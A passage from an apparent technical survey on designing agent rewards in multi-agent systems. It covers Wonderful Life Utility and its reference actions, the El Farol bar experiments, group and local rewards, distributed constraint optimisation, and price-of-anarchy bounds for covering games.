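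The problem is worse for an agent that compares whole policies (sets of action probabilities) by their average payoff. If the formula always uses the agent's actual policy, the average of the first term is $\sum_b p_i(b)\,G(b, a_{-i})$, which is what the second term subtracts. Every policy therefore earns zero on average, however good or bad it is for $G$. To avoid this, the subtracted probabilities have to stay fixed while the agent works out how to change its policy. The neural-network method COMA treats its policy-averaged baseline this way.

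Wolpert and Tumer say that there are ways around the problem, but that it is often easier to avoid it by choosing a reference that does not depend on the agent's probabilities. They suggest an "average" action. The designer adds one-seventh of a visit to every night and computes $G$ once, instead of averaging $G$ over the agent's seven possible nights. Physicists call this shortcut a mean-field approximation. It is exact if $G$ depends linearly on the agent's seven numbers, and it should be close if $G$ is smooth. In the bar problem, the agent's payoff is then roughly what a visitor adds on its own night minus what a visitor adds on an average night.

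An agent can't actually take the average action, but the action is fixed, so $G$ is still an exact potential. The designer needs a formula for $G$ that accepts fractions, which is easy with attendance figures but less obvious with half a sensor. If half a sensor means a sensor that is present half the time, the calculation again gives the aristocrat utility for a coin-tossing sensor.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the null action to a standard technique in economics, in which each player bears the costs and benefits that its presence creates for everyone else. They argue that economists who use this technique ignore noise, and they expect a reference near the agent's average behaviour to do better in most cases. Wolpert derives both WLU and the aristocrat utility from a more general theory, which also gives conditions under which neither should work well. He considers these conditions relatively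 rare.

### The 1999 bar experiments

In the bar experiments by Wolpert and colleagues, the 168 agents were very simple learners with no model of one another. Each agent kept seven estimates, one for the reward of attending each night. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended part of the way towards the reward it had just received. It then picked its next night at random, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the estimates. A temperature setting controlled how random the choice was, and it fell over time so that the agents experimented less.

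The experimenters compared equal division, the team reward, and a WLU whose reference action was staying at home. They averaged the results over 50 runs. In the version where only one night counted, that night had a weight of 7.

Teams rewarded with WLU reached the best arrangement in both versions. The reported speed-ups over the team reward imply that they needed roughly 250 to 300 weeks to do so when one night counted and under 220 when all seven did. WLU's advantage over equal division came from alignment rather than extra information, since an agent needs only the attendance on its own night to compute either WLU or its equal share.

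The researchers also varied the number of agents in the version where one night counted, as Wolpert and Tumer report in their survey. After 2,000 weeks, the team reward worked well in small groups but got worse as groups grew. Group size affected WLU much less, and equal division did badly at every size.

Using the same learning settings for all three rewards keeps the comparison simple, but one reward may suit those settings better than another. The 1999 work also tested WLU with only one reference action. According to the survey, a designer should choose the reference action that maximises learnability, but the survey itself uses the null action for simplicity.

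### Comparing references in 2001

Wolpert and Tumer returned to the question in 2001 with 60 agents and $c = 3$. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a $G$ of about 6.6 per week. An even spread gives about 3.4. They compared the team reward with WLU under three references:

- **Zeros:** the agent stays at home.
- **Ones:** the agent attends all seven nights.
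- **Average:** the agent makes one-seventh of a visit to each night.

The learners differed a little from those of 1999. They started with a period of purely random choices, gave more weight to recent rewards, and kept a constant temperature. According to the theory, each agent's reference should have been its own average action, updated as its behaviour changed. Wolpert and Tumer simplified this by giving every agent the same average, based on the random choices in the first period.

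On average over 100 runs of 500 weeks each, WLU with the average reference quickly reached the best arrangement, and WLU with zeros quickly reached a good one. The team reward and WLU with ones both did very badly.

The learnability figures for an even spread rank the references correctly but predict the gaps between them poorly. The figures for the average and zeros are almost equal, at 19 and 18, but their results in the experiment were clearly different. Ones also has seven times the learnability of the team reward, but this advantage did not show up in the results.

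Wolpert and Tumer also tested groups of different sizes, some with hundreds of agents. They scored each reward by how far it had moved the team from an even spread towards the best arrangement by week 500. The team reward did adequately in small groups but got worse as the groups grew. The WLU rewards performed much better in large groups, though how well depended on the reference action.

They then had each agent attend several nights a week. With three nights, an agent chose among seven patterns: nights 1 to 3, nights 2 to 4, and so on, wrapping around the end of the week. They again used 60 agents and 100 runs, but increased $c$ to 8. The average reference came close to the best possible result. Zeros did slightly worse than in the one-night problem, ones did almost as well as zeros, and all three references clearly beat the team reward.

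Wolpert and Tumer repeated this for every number of nights from one to six, raising $c$ from 3 to 15 to keep the crowding similar. The average reference did well throughout. Zeros did slightly worse as the number of nights grew, and the team reward did much worse. Ones did poorly when agents attended few nights but did as well as the average reference at six, where the two are nearly the same because an agent that attends six of the seven nights has an average attendance of six-sevenths per night. The same reference can therefore be nearly useless in one version of a problem and close to the best in another, depending on how well it matches what the agents typically do.

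The last test varied the temperature in the one-night problem. With the average reference, performance hardly changed until the temperature was so high that the agents were choosing almost at random. The zeros reference worked over a narrower range of temperatures. The team reward and the ones reference had narrower ranges still, and performed worse even at their best temperatures. Bad tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the team reward's poor results, especially since Wolpert and Tumer used the temperatures that worked best for each reward in the comparison across numbers of nights. The differences in range agree with Wolpert's later argument that a payoff with higher learnability leaves more room for error in setting the learning algorithm's parameters.

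The 500-week limit matters more. In 1999, with a larger group and a slightly different learner, agents given the team reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement when all seven nights counted. The 2001 results therefore show that agents learn slowly with the team reward, but not that they would never have reached the best arrangement.

The average reference also requires each agent to have the attendance figures for all seven nights, which loses one of WLU's practical advantages. It looks like the better choice if everyone already has those figures, but staying at home still gives good results when agents can see only their own night. None of the three references is an action the agents could take, so the experiments did not test using an ordinary action as the default when the designer has no alternative. The two-sensor example and the learnability figures both suggest that an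 ordinary action would be noisier than a null action.

### When other agents follow

Wolpert and colleagues also built a version of the bar problem in 1999 to make WLU fail. Each leader has two followers, who always attend the night their leader picks, whatever they choose themselves. Each group of a leader and its followers gets a score, and $G$ is the sum of these scores. The scores come from a table that covers every combination of nights, including those that can never occur.

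Wolpert and Tumer explain the problem with two nights, 0 and 1. A trio scores 1 if all three attend night 1, and 0 if all three attend night 0. Suppose the table also gives a score of 2 to a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1, a combination that can't happen. If the reference action is night 0, a leader that picks night 1 gets a reward of $1 - 2 = -1$, and a leader that picks night 0 gets $0 - 0 = 0$, so the leader learns to pick night 0, which is worse for $G$.

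The proof that WLU gives a potential game assumes that the other agents' actions stay the same when one agent switches. Here the followers switch too, so the proof does not apply. Replacing the whole trio's actions in the counterfactual fixes this. A leader that picks night 1 then gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and one that picks night 0 gets 0.

The experimenters first used a table designed to do as much damage as possible. They put the agents into random groups of three and replaced the actions of a whole group at once. $G$ started low and fell further. At week 500, a program regrouped the agents, putting together those whose past attendance was most closely correlated, and $G$ quickly rose to its maximum. With randomly generated tables, regrouping at week 2,000 caused a brief drop before $G$ reached its maximum. Both results are averages over 50 runs. The program had no information in advance about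 who followed whom, but it had hundreds of weeks of attendance records to learn from.

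## Groups that share one reward

In the leader-follower version of the bar problem, WLU worked once the counterfactual replaced the actions of a leader and both followers together. The same change helps when a designer can't reward each agent separately. Smyrnakis and Veres note that communication or other physical limits may allow only rewards that a whole group of robots shares. For example, a single instrument might measure the output of a whole crew. They offer WLU as a solution, but their formula replaces one robot's action at a time, which gives each robot its own reward. The group version comes from Wolpert and colleagues.

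### One payoff for the whole group

Divide the agents into groups, with each agent in exactly one. Let $a_g$ be the actions of the members of group $g$, $a_{-g}$ the actions of everyone outside it, and $r_g$ a list with one reference action for each member. Every member of the group receives

$$D_g(a) = G(a) - G(r_g, a_{-g}).$$

If every group has one member, the payoff is ordinary WLU. If one group contains everybody, the second term is a constant, so the payoff is the team reward minus that constant.

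The proof is the one for single agents with $g$ in place of $i$. Suppose some or all members of $g$ change their actions, from $a_g$ to $a_g'$, while everyone outside the group stays put. The subtracted term depends only on $r_g$ and $a_{-g}$, and neither has changed, so

$$D_g(a_g', a_{-g}) - D_g(a_g, a_{-g}) = G(a_g', a_{-g}) - G(a_g, a_{-g}).$$

When only one member changes its action, this equation is the definition of an exact potential game with $G$ as the potential. The equation also holds when several members change their actions, so $G$ is an exact potential of the smaller game in which each group is a single player that chooses all of $a_g$ at once.

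The second case matters when agents have to move together to leave a poor equilibrium. Suppose two robots can lift a crate only as a pair. $G$ is 3 if both lift, 1 if both do other work, and 0 if only one lifts. Both doing other work is an equilibrium under any payoffs that have $G$ as an exact potential, because neither robot gains by lifting alone. If the robots form a group and can agree to lift together, their shared reward rises by 2, exactly as $G$ does. Under separate WLU payoffs, with other work as the reference, the same move would raise each robot's payoff by 3.

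Group WLU removes the noise that other groups add to an agent's reward but leaves the noise from its teammates, so learnability falls as the group grows. Suppose each of 100 sensors has its own site, worth 1, and each is still experimenting and watches its site half the time. With "off" as the reference, a sensor with its own WLU payoff gets exactly 1 for watching and 0 for not watching. In a group of ten, the other nine members add noise with a variance of 2.25. Under the team reward, the other 99 sensors add a variance of 24.75, eleven times as much. The sensor's own choice changes its reward by 1 in all three cases.

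A designer who can choose the groups therefore wants them small. Wolpert and colleagues suggest grouping the agents that affect one another most, because agents with the same reward can't have conflicting goals.

### A global reward made of local terms

In many problems $G$ is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents:

$$G(a) = \sum_k w_k(a_{S_k}),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of agents whose actions affect term $k$. To compute agent $i$'s WLU, the designer evaluates this sum twice, once with $a_i$ and once with $r_i$. Any term whose set $S_k$ does not include $i$ has the same value both times and cancels. What remains is

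$$D_i(a) = \sum_{k:\, i \in S_k} \big[\, w_k(a_i, a_{S_k \setminus i}) - w_k(r_i, a_{S_k \setminus i}) \,\big].$$

Agent $i$ needs to know only the terms it affects and the actions of its neighbours, the agents that share those terms with it. For a group, the remaining terms are those that involve at least one member.

How much this saves depends on $G$. A sensor network in which each site is within range of three sensors has small neighbourhoods. In the bar problem, any of the 168 agents might attend on any night, so every agent is a neighbour of every other. Even so, an agent whose reference is staying at home needs only one attendance figure to calculate its reward.

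Computer scientists call a problem of this form a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls a variable, each term is a "constraint" that pays out according to the values of the variables in it, and the agents want the largest total. In 2011 Chapman, Rogers and colleagues, in *A unifying framework for iterative approximate best–response algorithms*, showed that such problems are potential games. They give each agent the sum of all the terms it takes part in:

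$$u_i(a) = \sum_{k:\, i \in S_k} w_k(a_{S_k}).$$

This is $D_i$ plus the value those terms would have under the reference action. Agent $i$ can't influence that extra amount, so $G$ is an exact potential here too. A footnote in the paper describes these payoffs as rewarding each agent for its marginal effect on $G$. They equal WLU only if the reference action makes all of the agent's terms zero, but the incentives are the same either way.

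One example is a colouring problem with three agents. A and B are each linked to C, every agent picks black or white, and a link scores 1 if its two ends differ. If A and B are both white, C's reward and the global reward $G$ are both 2 when C picks black and 0 when it picks white. If A is white and B is black, C's reward is 1 either way. A and B never need to know about each other, because neither one's colour is used to calculate the other's reward.

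Locality is useful in practice for these problems. Algorithms that guarantee the best solution can need messages or computations that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Chapman and colleagues point out that a typical sensor's buffer overflows quickly. In the simpler methods they study, agents tell their neighbours only their current action, but these methods can stop at a poor equilibrium.

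A group's payoff has to count each term once. Adding up the members' payoffs $u_i$ counts a link inside the group twice, which can reverse an incentive. In the colouring problem, let A and C form a group, and let the link between B and C be worth 1.5. If A is white and B is black, white is the better choice for C, because it gives a $G$ of 1.5 and black gives 1. But the sum of A's and C's payoffs is 1.5 for white and 2 for black, because black satisfies the link between A and C, which both payoffs count. Chapman and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the payoff of a set of agents so that it counts each constraint once.

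Some problems also have hard constraints that the agents must never break. Chapman and colleagues include them by multiplying the sum by zero whenever any hard constraint fails. $G$ is then no longer a sum of local terms, and WLU loses its locality. If a hard constraint fails, every agent not involved in it gets a WLU payoff of zero whatever it does, because both terms of $D_i$ are zero. If two hard constraints fail and no agent is involved in both, no single agent can raise $G$ above zero, so the team is stuck at an equilibrium where $G$ is zero. They warn that hard constraints create many poor equilibria. A large finite penalty for each violation would keep $G$ a sum of local terms and preserve WLU's locality, but agents might sometimes accept the penalty.

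Chapman and colleagues also prove a more general result. If agents play several small games at once, using the same action in each, and every small game has an exact potential, then the whole game has an exact potential equal to the sum of the small ones. This condition isn't necessary, although they say it is, and their proof doesn't cover that claim. For example, two agents could play two games of matching pennies at once, with their roles reversed in the second. Neither game has an exact potential, but each agent's payoffs from the two games cancel, so the combined game has a constant potential.

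Newer search methods rely on the same structure. The method in *GDBA Revisited* (2025) adds penalties to constraints during the search and coordinates their updates so that the two agents in a constraint always hold the same penalties for it. The paper shows that, because these penalties match, the agents play a potential game in every round. The potential is the total cost including the current penalties, so it changes from round to round and differs from the original objective.

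### When a group's own score is not enough

A designer might be tempted to simplify further and reward each group for its own score alone, leaving out its effect on other groups' scores. Let two groups each choose 0 or 1, and let their scores be

$$u_1 = a_1, \qquad u_2 = a_2 - 2a_1,$$

so that $G = u_1 + u_2 = a_2 - a_1$. Group 1 gains 1 by choosing 1, but this costs group 2 twice as much.

| $(a_1, a_2)$ | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | $G$ | $a_1 + a_2$ |
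|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each group raises its own score by 1 when it switches from 0 to 1, whatever the other does. The game therefore has an exact potential, $a_1 + a_2$, and the groups settle at (1, 1), where $G$ is 0, although $G$ would be 1 at (0, 1). As in the highway example, maximizing the potential does not maximize $G$.

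Under the local-terms formula, group 1's payoff should have included both scores, because its action appears in both. With 0 as the reference, WLU gives group 1 a payoff of $-a_1$ and group 2 a payoff of $a_2$, so the groups settle at (0, 1).

In other cases the groups' own scores have no potential, as when two groups play matching pennies for a stake of 1. One group's gain is the other's loss, so $G$ is always zero and their endless switching does not lower it. But suppose group 1, which wants to match, also scores an extra 0.5 for showing heads. $G$ is now 0.5 when group 1 shows heads and 0 otherwise. The bonus is too small to stop the switching, so when the groups pursue their own scores, group 1 keeps leaving heads and $G$ keeps falling back to 0. Under WLU, group 2's payoff never changes, because its choice makes no difference to $G$. Group 1 gains 0.5 by showing heads, so it settles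 on heads.

When nobody can redesign the payoffs, it may still be useful to know how far they are from having a potential. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes "near-potential" games, which have a function that changes by nearly the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If the two changes never differ by more than $\alpha$, then at the function's maximum no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its action alone. The paper develops a way for players to find the closest such function, within a chosen family, when each can evaluate only its own payoff and talk to its neighbours.

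For plain matching pennies, the smallest possible $\alpha$ is 2. As calculated earlier, the movers' gains over the four switches of the loop add up to 8, so any function must be wrong by 2 or more on at least one switch. A constant function achieves this minimum, so the best near-potential gives the players no guidance. A small $\alpha$ also doesn't show whether the function resembles $G$.

### The conditions from 1999

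The group proof covers one round of choices, in which a group's actions can't change what anyone else does. Most systems run for more than one round, and an agent's choice in one round may change other agents' choices in later rounds. Wolpert and colleagues therefore let $G$ depend on the whole history of the system and looked for conditions under which group WLU would still be aligned.

Each group that shares one reward is called a "subworld". A system is "constraint-aligned" if a change to the agents of one subworld at the starting time does not affect the later states of agents outside it. ("Constraint" refers here to the equations that govern how the system evolves, not to constraint optimisation.) A system is "subworld-factored" if such a change raises the subworld's payoff if and only if it raises $G$.

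A constraint-aligned system with group WLU is subworld-factored. The subtracted counterfactual term replaces the subworld's entire history with fixed values and keeps everyone else's history as it happened. In a constraint-aligned system, a change inside the subworld does not affect the history outside it. The counterfactual term is therefore the same before and after the change, and it cancels as in the one-round proof.

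The definition of subworld-factored deliberately considers one subworld at a time. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "weakly trivial" if any change that benefits every group also raises $G$, and they show why this condition is too weak. Any scores that add up to $G$ satisfy it, including drivers' travel times on a rush-hour road, and so do the scores $a_1$ and $a_2 - 2a_1$ above. Agents can still lower $G$ in such a system, because each agent changes its behaviour even when it alone gains, and the condition covers only changes that benefit every group.

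Few real systems are exactly constraint-aligned. In the bar problem, one visitor's choice changes the others' rewards this week, and so their choices in later weeks. Agents with individual WLU payoffs still reached the best arrangement. Wolpert and colleagues attributed this to the agents influencing one another only indirectly, through what they learned.

In their survey, Wolpert and Tumer drop the requirement that the groups be separate. They define an agent's "effect set" as everything in the system that would change if the agent's state at the starting time changed, including other agents' later states. WLU is aligned if the counterfactual replaces at least the whole effect set. Effect sets can overlap, so each agent can have its own. Replacing a larger set is safer when the designer isn't sure who influences whom, but it usually adds noise, and replacing the whole system gives the team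 reward again. Wolpert and Tumer recommend starting with a guess at the set and correcting it from data.

### Changing the groups during a run

The leader-follower experiment tested whether a program could make such corrections. Giving each leader and follower a separate payoff badly violates constraint alignment. Regrouping the agents by their past attendance brought $G$ to its maximum, and the comparison runs show how much this result depended on the right groups.

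With the most damaging table of scores, teams did best when every leader was in the same group as its two followers, and worst when all three were in different groups. Teams in random groups of three did only slightly better than the worst case until the program regrouped them.

A random group does almost nothing to help a leader because it contains the wrong followers, which leave any misleading incentive in place and add noise from another trio. In the earlier two-night example, a score of 2 for an impossible combination steers leaders towards night 0, the worse night. If leader 1's group contains leader 2's followers instead of its own, and leader 2's trio is on night 0, leader 1 gets $1 - 2 = -1$ when its own trio is on night 1 and 0 when it chooses night 0. If leader 2's trio moves to night 1, both rewards shift by the same amount, so leader 1 still gets 1 less for choosing the better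 night.

With randomly generated tables, teams that stayed in their random groups had stopped improving by week 2,000. When the program regrouped other teams that week, $G$ dropped briefly, probably because regrouping changed the agents' rewards while their estimates were still based on the old ones.

The test was easy for the program because it always formed groups of three, which was the right size, and because followers copied their leaders perfectly, so the members of a true trio had identical attendance records. Correlation would be less reliable if influence were partial, or if unrelated agents had learned to prefer the same night. The experiment still shows that a designer can use attendance records to repair group WLU without a model of who influences whom.

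### Making payoffs more local than the global reward allows

With the local-terms formula, an agent can ignore everyone outside its neighbourhood, but $G$ determines who is in that neighbourhood. If every agent's action affects every term of $G$, each agent's WLU may depend on the whole team. Li and Marden (2013), in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, identify this as a limit of WLU and aim to let the designer choose who affects whose payoff.

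They first show that ordinary payoffs can't achieve this in general. No single formula can guarantee optimal equilibria if it pays each agent according to its own action, its neighbours' actions and the options open to them, without using the agents' identities. The counterexample uses two problems on the same network of six agents. Each agent in the second problem has the same surroundings as some agent in the first, so copying the first problem's solution across produces an equilibrium of the second, but not its best solution. The proof doesn't rule out payoffs tailored to one particular network.

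They get round this by giving the agents extra variables to act on. Each agent $i$ chooses a number $v_i$, and the team wants to minimise a function $C(v_1, \dots, v_n)$. Agent $i$ also stores an estimate $e_i^k$ of every agent $k$'s number, and these estimates are the added "state variables". In each round an agent can change its own number and transfer parts of its estimates to its neighbours in a communication network.

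At the start, agent $k$ sets its estimate of its own number, $v_k$, to $n v_k$, and every other agent's estimate of that number is zero. When agent $k$ raises $v_k$ by 1, it raises its own estimate of it by $n$. When an agent transfers an amount to a neighbour, its own estimate falls by that amount and the neighbour's rises by the same amount. The estimates of $v_k$ therefore always add up to $n v_k$, so their average is always correct, even when every individual estimate is wrong. If the agents' estimates come to agree, they must all equal $v_k$.

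The design is easiest to check in the form the two authors gave it in a follow-up, *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization with a time varying communication graph*. Let $N_i$ be agent $i$ and its neighbours, and let $e_j$ be agent $j$'s full list of estimates after the round's changes. Agent $i$ tries to minimise

$$J_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} C(e_j) + \alpha \Big[ \sum_{j \in N_i} \sum_k (e_j^k)^2 - n v_i^2 \Big],$$

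where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The potential is the same expression summed over the whole team:

$$\Phi = \sum_j C(e_j) + \alpha \Big[ \sum_j \sum_k (e_j^k)^2 - n \sum_k v_k^2 \Big].$$

Agent $i$'s action can change only its own number, its own estimates and its neighbours' estimates. Every term of $\Phi$ that contains one of these is also in $J_i$, and the rest cancel from the change in $\Phi$, as they do when $G$ is a sum of local terms. $J_i$ and $\Phi$ therefore change by the same amount.

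The potential $\Phi$ differs from the team's cost but leads to the same solution. Because the estimates of agent $k$'s number average to $v_k$, the bracket in $\Phi$ equals the total squared error of all the estimates, which is zero only when every estimate is correct. If $C$ is convex (bowl-shaped), its average over the agents' estimates is at least its value at the average estimate, and that value is the true cost. So wrong estimates can't bring $\Phi$ below the minimum it reaches with correct ones. Li and Marden prove that at every equilibrium the estimates are correct and the numbers minimise $C$.

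The original design used a different penalty, based on the differences between an agent's estimates and its neighbours'. As printed in the conference version by Li and Marden, this penalty does not match the potential that the paper assigns to it. Suppose three agents in a line have estimates of 0, 0 and 10 for the same number, and agent 1 transfers 1 to agent 2, leaving −1, 1 and 10. Agent 1's penalty rises from 0 to 4, but the sum of squared differences along the line falls from 100 to 85, because agent 2 is now closer to agent 3. Agent 1's penalty doesn't include the difference between agents 2 and 3. The follow-up's penalty doesn't have this fault.

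The original design still worked in simulation. Ten agents arranged in a chain split their traffic among five routes, and each communicated with at most two others. Their total cost was higher in the early rounds than under a method in which every agent knew everyone's traffic, but they took a similar time to converge. The design also worked in a smaller problem with three agents, where the agents took steps of different sizes and each skipped a tenth of the rounds at random. The follow-up extends the guarantee to networks whose links come and go, if the steps are small enough, the agents' numbers and estimates stay bounded, and the network is connected at least once in every period of some fixed length.

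Each agent stores $n$ estimates, so the team stores $n^2$, and Li and Marden leave open whether fewer would be enough. Every agent also needs to know the formula for $C$ to evaluate it at its estimates. The optimality result requires a convex cost and continuous actions, and the bar problem meets neither condition. WLU doesn't require either one, but the resulting game can still have poor equilibria.

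## How good the equilibria are

The joint actions that maximise $G$ are always equilibria under WLU, but a team can also stop at an equilibrium where $G$ is much lower.

### How bad an equilibrium can get

For an arbitrary $G$, WLU doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium achieves any fixed fraction of the optimum. For example, suppose two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, and $G$ is 10 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. At $(b, b)$, an agent that switches alone lowers $G$ from 1 to 0, and its WLU payoff falls by the same amount. So $(b, b)$ is an equilibrium, with a tenth of the best possible $G$. If $G$ were 0.001 at $(b, b)$ instead of 1, $(b, b)$ would still be an equilibrium, with one ten-thousandth of the best possible $G$. The team reward has the same equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee a fixed fraction either.

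In game theory, the price of anarchy is $G$ at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible $G$, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a class of problems, each is the lowest value in the class. With WLU, the price of stability is always 1, and the price of anarchy in this game is 0.1.

Larger teams can do even worse when agents reinforce one another. Suppose 20 agents choose between two sites, and $j$ agents produce $j^2$ at site A or $39j^2$ at site B. With everyone at A, $G$ is 400. An agent that moves to B alone lowers A's output by 39 and adds 39 at B, so it gains nothing by moving. With everyone at B, $G$ would be 15,600, which is 39 times as much. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) gives an exact formula for the price of anarchy when each extra agent at a site adds at least as much as the one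 before. For 20 agents and values that grow as $j^2$, WLU's price of anarchy is 1/39, so this example is the worst case. Equal division has a price of anarchy of 1/20, the best guarantee possible with payoffs based on the number of agents at a site.

### Diminishing returns and the half bound

The guarantee is much better when agents' contributions overlap instead of reinforcing one another. To state it, let $G(S)$ be the global reward from any set $S$ of agents' actions, including sets in which some agents do nothing, with $G(\emptyset) = 0$. $G$ is monotone if adding an action never lowers it. It is submodular if an action adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one: whenever $S \subseteq T$,

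$$G(T \cup \{e\}) - G(T) \le G(S \cup \{e\}) - G(S).$$

Covering problems have both properties. An extra sensor never uncovers a site, and it adds fewer new sites when the others already cover more. The bar problem isn't monotone, because an extra visitor on a crowded night lowers $G$. The game with values 10 and 1 isn't submodular, because an agent choosing $a$ adds nothing by itself but adds 10 if the other agent has also chosen $a$.

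Vetta proved in 2002 that if $G$ is monotone and submodular, every equilibrium reaches at least half the optimum. For WLU the proof takes five steps. Let $A$ be the set of actions at some equilibrium, $A_{-i}$ the same set without agent $i$'s action, and $A^* = \{a_1^*, \dots, a_n^*\}$ an optimal set.

1. Adding the equilibrium actions to the optimal ones can't lower $G$, so
$$G(A^*) \le G(A \cup A^*).$$
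2. Build the combined set by starting from $A$ and adding the optimal actions one at a time:
$$G(A \cup A^*) = G(A) + \sum_i \big[G(A \cup \{a_1^*, \dots, a_i^*\}) - G(A \cup \{a_1^*, \dots, a_{i-1}^*\})\big].$$
3. By submodularity, $a_i^*$ adds at least as much to the smaller set $A_{-i}$, so each bracket is at most
$$G(A_{-i} \cup \{a_i^*\}) - G(A_{-i}).$$
(If $a_i^*$ is already in $A$, the bracket is zero and this bound can't be negative.)
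4. That bound is the WLU payoff, with the null action as reference, that agent $i$ would get by switching alone to $a_i^*$. At an equilibrium it can't exceed the agent's current payoff, $G(A) - G(A_{-i})$.
5. These current payoffs add up to at most $G(A)$. If the agents join one at a time, their additions sum to exactly $G(A)$, and by submodularity each adds at least as much on joining as it would if it joined last.

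Together these give $G(A^*) \le G(A) + G(A)$, so $G(A)$ is at least half the optimum.

*Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) restates Vetta's theorem for a wider range of payoffs. Each agent must receive at least its marginal contribution, and the payoffs must sum to at most $G$. The theorem also covers equilibria in which agents randomise. The team reward breaks the second condition, since $n$ agents each receive $G$, but the bound still holds because the team reward has the same equilibria as WLU. WLU has these equilibria whatever the reference action, so the bound holds for every choice of reference action.

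No higher fraction holds for all such problems. Suppose agent 1 can cover site $x$ or site $y$, each worth 1, and agent 2 can cover $x$ or a worthless site. If agent 1 covers $x$ and agent 2 covers the worthless site, $G$ is 1. This is an equilibrium because agent 1 gains nothing by moving to $y$, and agent 2 gains nothing by joining agent 1 at $x$. But $G$ would be 2 if agent 1 covered $y$ and agent 2 covered $x$.

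Both agents are indifferent here, so random tie-breaking could move them out of the equilibrium. But a small change to the values removes the ties. If $y$ is worth 0.99 and agent 2's other site is worth 0.01, either agent strictly loses by moving alone, and $G$ is 1.01 instead of the possible 1.99.

The loss is smaller when a second agent at a site still adds something. Marden and Roughgarden's *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* gives an example with the same structure in which two agents at a site produce $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one. At the poor equilibrium, $G$ is $\sqrt{2}$, about 71% of the optimum of 2.

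Vetta's second bound takes this into account through the curvature $c$, the largest share of an action's stand-alone value that other actions can remove. Every equilibrium reaches at least $1/(1+c)$ of the optimum. If contributions add up, $c$ is 0 and every equilibrium is optimal. If an action can lose all its value, as in covering problems, $c$ is 1 and the bound is again one half.

Marden and Roughgarden suggest adding agents as another remedy, and they prove bounds for larger teams under equal division. Vetta's argument gives a similar result for WLU. With $l$ copies of every agent, step 4 can use the copy that earns the least, and the total in step 5 shrinks to $G(A)/l$. Every equilibrium of the larger team then reaches at least $l/(l+1)$ of the original team's optimum, which is two-thirds if the designer doubles the team.

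### Payoffs with a better worst case

A designer can also improve the guarantee by giving up WLU. In a covering problem, suppose an agent at a site worth $v$ receives $v f(j)$ when $j$ agents are there. Under WLU, $f(1)$ is 1 and the other values are 0. In 2009 Martin Gairing found the values of $f$ with the highest price of anarchy. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, give formulas for both ratios when $f$ never rises with $j$. If at most $k$ agents can share a site, the price of anarchy is $1/(1+\chi)$, where $\chi$ is the largest of $(k-1)f(k)$ and the differences $j f(j) - f(j+1)$ for $j < k$. The price of stability is the lowest value of $1/(1 + (j-1)f(j))$. For $k = 10$:

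| Payoffs | $f(1)$ | $f(2)$ | $f(3)$ | $f(10)$ | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equal division | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gairing's rule | 1 | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

As $k$ grows, the guarantee of Gairing's rule approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632. When all agents have the same options, no centralised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

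Gairing's rule works by giving agents a positive payoff even when they share a site. In the example with sites $x$ and $y$, agent 2 now gets 0.418 by joining agent 1 at $x$, so it leaves the worthless site. Agent 1's payoff drops to 0.418, so it moves to $y$ for a payoff of 1, and $G$ reaches 2.

But rewarding agents for sharing a site can also keep them together when they should spread out. Suppose ten agents can all cover a site worth 1, and each also has a private site worth 0.064. The best arrangement puts one agent at the common site and the other nine at their private sites, for a $G$ of 1.576. Under Gairing's rule, an agent receives about 0.065 at the common site even when all ten are there, so in the only equilibrium all ten go there and $G$ is 1. Under WLU, every equilibrium of this problem is optimal.

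Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable when agents see only their own options and how many others have chosen them. Any rule that guarantees a price of anarchy above one half has a price of stability below 1. For large teams, a price of anarchy of 0.6 limits the price of stability to 0.75, and when the price of anarchy is $1 - 1/e$, the price of stability is also $1 - 1/e$. If payoffs are never negative and never rise as more agents choose the same option, WLU is the only rule with a price of stability of 1.

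Giving agents more information removes the conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the best site it could have to itself with the best uncovered site that a chain of moves could reach. In such a chain, one agent takes another's place, and the displaced agent moves on. An agent uses Gairing's rule if the chain leads to a better site and WLU otherwise. In the $x$ and $y$ example, agent 2 could have only a worthless site to itself, but taking $x$ would push agent 1 to $y$, so agent 2 uses Gairing's rule and moves to $x$. The combined rule keeps Gairing's price of anarchy and has a price of stability of 1.

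The same approach works beyond covering. The first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), by Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, shows how to solve a linear program of manageable size to compute the exact price of anarchy and the payoffs that maximise it. Paccagnan and Marden apply this to vehicles that each destroy a target with probability $p$. For WLU, their formula for the price of anarchy simplifies to $1/(1+p)$. They also generated 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and $p = 0.8$, and searched each exhaustively for its worst equilibrium.

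| Payoffs | Proved price of anarchy | Lowest ratio in 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| WLU | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal division | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised payoffs also gave fewer poor results across the whole set, although they were designed only to improve the worst case. Each vehicle had only two possible targets, which may partly explain why no result came close to the proved limits. In a separate simulation of 100 data caches, rewarded by equal division or Gairing's rule, best response reached an equilibrium within 11 rounds.

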